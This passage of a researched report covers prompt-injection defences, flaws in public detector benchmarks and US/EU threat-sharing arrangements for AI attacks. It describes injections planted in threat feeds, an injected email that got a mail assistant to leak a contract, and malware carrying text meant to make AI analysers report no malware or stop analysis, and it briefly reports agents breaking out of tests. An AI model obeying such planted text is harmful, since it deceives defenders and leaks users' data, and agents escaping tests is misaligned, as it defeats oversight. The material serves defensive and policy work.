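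Before Gazani and colleagues' system sends a response, the model checks that the response recommends one of four approved actions: blocking an address, deleting a file, stopping a process or doing nothing. The researchers didn't separately measure how many attacks this check stopped. It should reject a command to change the firewall, but if an injection gets the model to recommend deleting the wrong file, the check allows it because deleting a file is an approved action. Ordinary software could compare the action with the list more reliably than a language model.

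### Updating a filter after a new attack

Anthropic's *Rapid Response* study (2024) assumed that some jailbreaks will get through and tested how quickly a defender could block similar ones. The researchers took one example of each jailbreak strategy, had a language model generate many variants, and used these to update several kinds of defence. The best method, a filter trained on the variants, cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for attacks less similar to the examples.

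Piet and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that this approach works poorly against unfamiliar attack methods. Their retrained detector kept up with familiar jailbreaks but missed most attacks from automated methods that were not in its training data. One example may be enough to block close variants, but somebody has to find and report it first.

Newer proposals haven't all been through the same kind of test. Gazani and colleagues suggest adding the wording of the attacks their guardrails missed to the guardrails' examples, but they don't report testing that change. msuiche's *autoextdetector* describes a program that looks for malicious packages rather than injections. When one of its 14 detectors raises a false alarm, the program rewrites the detector and tests the new version in a sandbox, without human involvement. msuiche says the program improves each time, but confirming that would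 also require measuring missed attacks, because narrowing a rule to remove a false alarm can let a real attack through.

A fair test of any update to the rules needs attacks collected after the update, and harmless text to check whether false alarms have increased. Even this test understates the risk, because attackers who adapt to a known filter get past it much more often than the attacks in a fixed test set do.

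### Why public test sets flatter detectors

Many detector scores come from public collections of prompt injections. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a review by HiddenLayer, a security company with its own injection detector, recommends four of these collections, advises caution with two and rejects six. It identifies several problems that can make detectors look better than they are. Krawczyk and colleagues use the review's three grades.

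| Problem | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | Weak variants of DAN and plain orders to ignore instructions | Detectors trained on known attacks score well but may miss current ones |
| Mixed subjects | A collection of 662 prompts that mostly seek politically biased answers | Spotting a political or toxic subject counts as spotting an attack |
| Contest entries | HackAPrompt, with 602,000 prompts, many of them meant to make a model print one boastful phrase | Recognising that phrase earns a high score |
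| Recycled data | Two collections of 535,000 entries each, one merged from several others and one repackaged from HackAPrompt | A detector may have trained on the prompts in its test |

Wrong labels can also lower a detector's score. Some harmful entries in the merged collection are labeled harmless, so a detector that correctly flags them appears to raise false alarms.

HiddenLayer checked its grades by sending samples from four collections to three language models and counting refusals. The models refused HackAPrompt's entries much less often than the attacks in the better collections, and HiddenLayer takes this as a sign that HackAPrompt's entries are weak. It concedes that the strongest attacks also produce few refusals, because the model complies. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't distinguish weak attacks from strong ones, so someone still has to read the models' answers. Krawczyk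 and colleagues adopt HiddenLayer's grades without adding a test of their own.

Even a well-labelled collection can mislead, because its share of attacks is far too high. In the Qualifire benchmark, one of the four that HiddenLayer recommends, 40% of the 5,000 entries are attacks. The detector from the web example would flag 1,980 of the 2,000 attacks and about three of the 3,000 harmless entries. More than 99% of its alarms would be real, compared with 1% on the web. The benchmark is also too small to measure such a low false-alarm rate precisely. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 3,000 harmless entries could still have a rate as high as 0.1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which produced 1,000 false alarms per million pages in the web example.

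Lakera, another security company, tried to avoid overlap between training and test data in its PINT benchmark by using examples that it says no detector is "directly trained on". A detector could still have trained on very similar prompts. HiddenLayer recommends testing in the application itself, since serious attacks on a particular system may look more like its normal traffic than like anything in a public collection. A company can test for false alarms on its own mail. If a detector flags none of 30,000 ordinary emails, the company can be fairly confident that the false-alarm rate on similar mail is below 0.01%.

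### When the intelligence carries the attack

Threat intelligence about prompt injection often contains injections, and many defenders now have a language model read it. Gazani and colleagues describe how an attacker could report a malicious IP address to a public threat feed and put instructions in the description field. The text would stay there until an unrelated event led a SOC's software to look up the address and pass the description to its model. An intruder who compromised the feed's provider could plant the same text in its replies. The researchers tested their defences only on poisoned logs, so their result of 18 out of 20 is weak evidence of how well the defences would work on feeds.

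Shared NOVA rules create a similar vulnerability, because the `llm` line of a rule is itself a prompt. A company that automatically loads other people's rules lets strangers write instructions for its detector, so a person should read that line before the company loads the rule.

Malware can also contain text meant for the AI models that analyze it. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an unfinished program uploaded anonymously in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. It contained an instruction for any AI examining the code to report no malware. Check Point Research tried the sample on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. McHugh recommends recording the technique anyway, since a better-written version may work. The damage could go beyond a wrong verdict, because some human analysts let the model run commands on their computers.

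A more elaborate sample appeared a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a program that spies on Macs and steals data, and links it to North Korea with high confidence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, the program contains 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, disk errors and other failures. They imitate an AI analysis tool's internal messages and are meant to make it stop the analysis. A filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" could easily miss an invented disk error. Finding the messages in the file doesn't show that they ever worked, but as a precaution, a company can have a person review every sample whose analysis stops early.

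Unit 42 took a different precaution with its report on injected web pages. At the top, it advises against having an AI agent read the page. It then tells any agent reading the page to treat the content as educational, not to follow the commands it quotes, not to extract text from its images, and not to open the links among its indicators. The weakness of this notice is that it only affects agents that take instructions from web pages, which is the behaviour Unit 42 warns about. An attacker could also copy the notice to make a malicious page look respectable. Warnings did help in the *CounterSteer* tests, but they were part of the test scenario, not a publisher's notice on a web page.

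To publish malicious web addresses safely, analysts such as Unit 42 write "hxxps" for "https" and put brackets around the dots so that nobody opens the link by accident. There is no equivalent method for injected text, because a language model can often interpret text despite altered spelling.

TechRadar's *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* reports the Gaslight researchers' advice to treat malware samples as hostile input and isolate the AI systems that analyse them. The same precautions make sense for threat feeds. Ordinary software can read the addresses, hashes and version numbers, and a model that summarises the descriptions doesn't need permission to block anything or send mail.

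## Who shares this intelligence, and what holds sharing back?

A threat feed can only warn a company about an attack that somebody else has reported. In many sectors, victims can report to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects reports from its members and passes warnings to the rest. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes ISACs as central data-sharing hubs for owners and operators of key infrastructure such as water, finance and healthcare. An ISAC lets a company warn its competitors without publicly admitting that an attack on it succeeded.

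### From one victim to the other members

Members label the information they share under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how far recipients may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the labels.

| Label | Who else may see the report |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the people who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues in the recipient's organisation who need it |
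| TLP:AMBER | Those colleagues, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose an email to Marlowe, the invented insurance broker, contains a hidden instruction that gets the mail assistant to attach a client's contract to a reply. An employee approves the reply without looking at the attachment, and Marlowe only notices two days later. It then sends its ISAC a report marked TLP:AMBER, with the injected text, the sender's domain and a list of the assistant's permissions.

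An ISAC analyst removes Marlowe's name and the contract details, labels the technique and sends a warning to the members. A bank searches its mail for the domain and finds two similar messages, which its own assistant had ignored. Once the bank reports them, the analyst can tell all the members that the attacker has more than one target.

The label can also keep the warning from people who need it. Under TLP:AMBER, the bank may tell its clients but not the maker of its mail assistant, because a supplier isn't a client. Yet the maker may be the only company able to block the route the contract took, so Marlowe should report the attack to it directly. If Marlowe had chosen TLP:RED, the analyst would have needed its permission to warn anyone. TLP isn't legally binding, so it works only if members trust each other to respect the labels.

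### What CISA wants victims to send

In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber agency, published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, voluntary guidance on reporting attacks on AI. Reports go to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry and other governments. CISA checks, anonymises and adds to each report, then may share it as far as the report's Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label allows.

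The playbook's checklist covers the usual hashes, domains and addresses, plus the model's name, version and source, any agent platform in use, and the outside systems the model could reach. CISA also asks for the adversarial prompt and the response that shows it worked. It directs reporters to use its separate vulnerability-reporting channel for proofs of concept that aren't widely known.

These fields suit an injection like the one at Marlowe. They are less useful for many jailbreaks, because the playbook excludes "AI safety topics" such as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. The playbook covers a jailbreak that gets an agent to reveal passwords, but probably not one that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison.

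CISA may also have too few people to act on what it receives. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) says President Trump "hollowed out" the agency and that many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators are frozen. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from public discussions of that task force in November.

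### Two bodies called AI-ISAC

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would probably let AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government.

By February 2026, the government's AI-ISAC was still a memo, and officials had made no decision on it. Nick Andersen of CISA said there were several options and no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel it needed to set up "a separate, parallel group" later. But a private body had already launched under the same name in October 2025. A company invited to join an "AI-ISAC" should check who runs it and shouldn't assume that the government's plans or protections apply to it.

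### ANCHOR-CI and the missing legal shield

In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) abolished CIPAC, a framework for councils in which companies and officials had discussed threats to infrastructure for nearly two decades. According to a policy brief from the think tank FDD (2026), the oil and gas sector then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS could restore legal protections. This is fairly direct evidence that legal risk can stop companies from sharing, at least in one sector.

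DHS announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, about 15 months later. It allows councils for single sectors, links between sectors, industries that span several sectors, and regions. Smart Cities Dive reports that CISA approves the members and that the system runs for renewable two-year terms. AI developers sell to almost every sector, so an industry council would seem to suit them best.

Critics note that the filing that set up ANCHOR-CI leaves out CIPAC's liability protections. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, those protections had let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure.

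CIPAC also exempted its councils from rules such as the requirement that advisory meetings be public, according to FDD. A closed meeting makes it easier to speak frankly, but it doesn't stop a customer from suing over what a company admits there. Before describing an incident in an ANCHOR-CI council, a company should have a lawyer check what the charter protects.

### Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds

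In July 2026, the White House (2026) announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle and said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities. The Treasury runs it with help from CISA and the Pentagon. The executive order behind it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines its work as coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, confirming the findings, and prioritising and distributing patches.

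Gold Eagle is therefore mainly for software flaws that AI tools discover, not for reports of attacks on AI systems. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes flaws found with AI, though its headline could give the wrong impression. A bug like the one in Cursor's command allowlist might qualify, because an AI agent is also software, but a jailbreak or a poisoned dataset has no obvious place in Gold Eagle. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that companies should report an attack in progress through the existing incident channels.

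Security experts disagree about whether Gold Eagle is needed. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector already does the job well. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, sees value in a clearinghouse that confirms reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she doubts that the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles the reports, has enough analysts.

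The expected caseload illustrates her doubt. In October, a CISA official said the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. If an analyst spent half an hour on each of 200,000 cases, the work would take 100,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for nearly 60 people. An AI system is meant to sort the cases first, which would reduce the analysts' work but make the system's mistakes matter more.

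Moussouris also warns that a central store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target. The same objection applies to any central collection of working jailbreaks, which might stay useful to a thief for longer because there is usually no patch for them.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The main legal protection for sharing in the United States is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A company that shares either with the government under the Act's rules keeps its legal privilege and its rights in proprietary information. The public can't obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information requests, and regulators can't use it in enforcement against the company. Sharing through the system that DHS runs for this purpose also protects the company from liability.

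DHS guidance from 2016 explains how the protections apply when companies share with each other, according to Defense Daily. Wiley's lawyers say the Act also protects competitors who work together on cyber security from antitrust claims. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* from CNA.

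As of mid-November 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress originally set it to expire at the end of September 2025, then revived it that autumn after a lapse of about six weeks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reports the latest short extension. Articles that give 30 September 2026 as the expiry date are out of date.

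The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support the extension, but a Senate vote to open debate on its own version failed in July. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

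Companies could still share information if the Act lapsed again, but their lawyers would have more reason to object. A White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

### Is a jailbreak a "cyber threat indicator"?

CISA's playbook says AI-related information is protected if it meets the Act's definitions, but doesn't specify which attacks on AI those definitions cover. The Act defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as a vulnerability, a way of exploiting one or a method of defeating a security control. The underlying threat must be able to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. Conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service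 doesn't count as a threat. The table applies this definition to four kinds of report, though a court might interpret the definition differently.

| Information | Likely to qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An injected email that made an assistant leak files | Yes | It describes an attack on confidential data |
| The hash of a model file that opens a connection to an attacker | Yes | It identifies malicious code |
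| Hashes of records planted to give a model a backdoor | Probably | They identify an attempt to corrupt a system |
| A jailbreak that gets a consumer chatbot to write malware | Doubtful | The chatbot's own data and operation may be unharmed, and the user may only have broken its terms |

It is unclear whether the Act covers jailbreaks that defeat refusal training, which AI developers would most often want to share with each other. A developer could argue that refusal training is a security control. But the Act defines a control in terms of protecting a system and its information, while refusals mostly protect other people from what the system produces. Adding a definition of AI to the Act wouldn't by itself resolve this.

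The Act also requires companies to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. That is easy with a file hash, but a poisoned set of sample emails or a long jailbreak conversation may contain names throughout, so someone has to review it before it is shared.

### Sharing among developers, through MITRE and in Europe

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. Under the agreement, a member could learn about a jailbreak that had been reported only to another member. But the agreement doesn't directly help companies that only rent a model, or developers outside the forum.

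MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, started an incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Organisations submit accounts of attacks on their AI systems, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with a trusted group. The scheme suits companies that run agents better than an agreement among developers does, because these companies can describe what the agent was allowed to do and what happened. However, because the accounts are anonymised, readers may not be able to tell whether two of them describe the same attack.

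Europe relies more on legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, will also have to notify national authorities, normally within 15 days. A serious incident involves harm such as a death, major disruption to critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A failed injection or a jailbreak that harms nobody wouldn't qualify, although either could be a useful warning.

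The EU's general cyber security rules have shorter deadlines. Under the NIS2 directive, operators in sectors such as energy and transport must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports go to authorities, so other companies benefit only if the authorities pass on a warning. The directive also provides for voluntary sharing between companies.

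Under the UK's 2018 network security rules, operators of essential services had 72 hours to report significant incidents, whether or not AI was involved. Other companies can report voluntarily to the National Cyber Security Centre, which has also run a platform where members exchange threat information. The UK AI Security Institute learns about attacks by helping to run the red-teaming competitions with Gray Swan.

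### Should anyone publish a working jailbreak?

Defenders need real examples to test their systems, but attackers can use the same examples. In 2023, Zou and colleagues released their optimised suffixes and code in full after telling several developers. They argued that any dedicated team could have found the method. Giarrusso and Piet and their colleagues have also released collections of jailbreaks. Full release lets every company test its own combination of model, instructions and filters, including companies that no developer would think to warn.

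Others prefer to delay publication. Anthropic's researchers briefed other developers in confidence before publishing many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. A delay gives the maker of ordinary software time to release a patch, but it is much harder to know how long to wait with a jailbreak. A developer might honestly report a jailbreak as fixed when rewording it often gets past the fix, as Shen and colleagues found with ChatGPT. Publication would then still give attackers a good starting point.

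To limit misuse, MLCommons shares only descriptions of how its jailbreaks work. However, a defender with only a description must write the attack before testing a system against it, and a badly written version may fail where the original would have succeeded. In Anthropic's *Rapid Response* study, one example of each strategy was enough to build a filter that blocked most similar attacks.

The evidence on whether publishing attacks causes harm is mixed. Security researchers published data-theft prompts in 2025, but Google's researchers saw no significant use of them on the public web, which suggests that publication doesn't automatically lead to attacks. Some attackers even seem to fear publicity, like the users who kept the "Anarchy" jailbreaks off public sites, presumably to stop developers from blocking them. But a tested collection saves an attacker from having to find out which prompts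 work, and in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* a few queries from such a collection were enough to break most agents.

Publishing one prompt that is already circulating therefore probably does little extra harm, but publishing a large, tested collection is riskier. It makes sense to share the collection's full text in confidence with developers and testers, and to publish only the mechanisms, affected models and success rates. The weak point is deciding who counts as a tester. If only large developers qualify, a small company running an open-weight model may have only the published description and lack the expertise to turn it into a test.

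### How much sharing takes place?

Few figures on use are public, and some of those describe plans rather than actual use. Gold Eagle, for example, is preparing for "hundreds of thousands" of cases, but the White House's announcement doesn't give the number of reports the platform had received. Cybersecurity Dive's account a month later gives no number of reports received or flaws fixed. Moussouris urged the Treasury to establish a baseline so that people could later tell whether the project had helped.

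Sharing through a large system can also fall while the law behind it stays in force. In 2024, the DHS inspector general reported that CISA's automated sharing service exchanged 93% fewer indicators in 2022 than in 2020, mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Those were mostly ordinary cyber indicators. A count can mislead when most of it comes from one source, and a rising count wouldn't show that members found the material useful.

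The time from first sighting to warning is known only for individual cases. PyPI heard about the malicious LiteLLM packages within an hour and a half, while the first advisories on postmark-mcp took nine days. Both attacks affected public packages, which outsiders can inspect. A warning about an injection in private email could easily take longer, because only the victim and its suppliers can see the attack.

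AI companies have sometimes taken much longer to report incidents involving their own agents. CNA reports that OpenAI and others took weeks or months to disclose that agents had broken out of tests, and disclosed some cases only after independent researchers had found them. These agents were the attackers rather than the targets, but the companies had similar reasons to keep quiet. On 12 November, the White House task force discussed national standards for reporting AI safety incidents and ways for infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

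One of four bills that House Republicans introduced would create an investigations board at CISA to study major cyber incidents, including some that involve AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. These limits may make companies more willing to share information, but the board's reports would come out long after other companies needed a warning.

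Even a timely warning helps only if recipients act on it. A public warning about the compromised Trivy scanner came out the day before the LiteLLM attack, but the stolen publishing password still worked.
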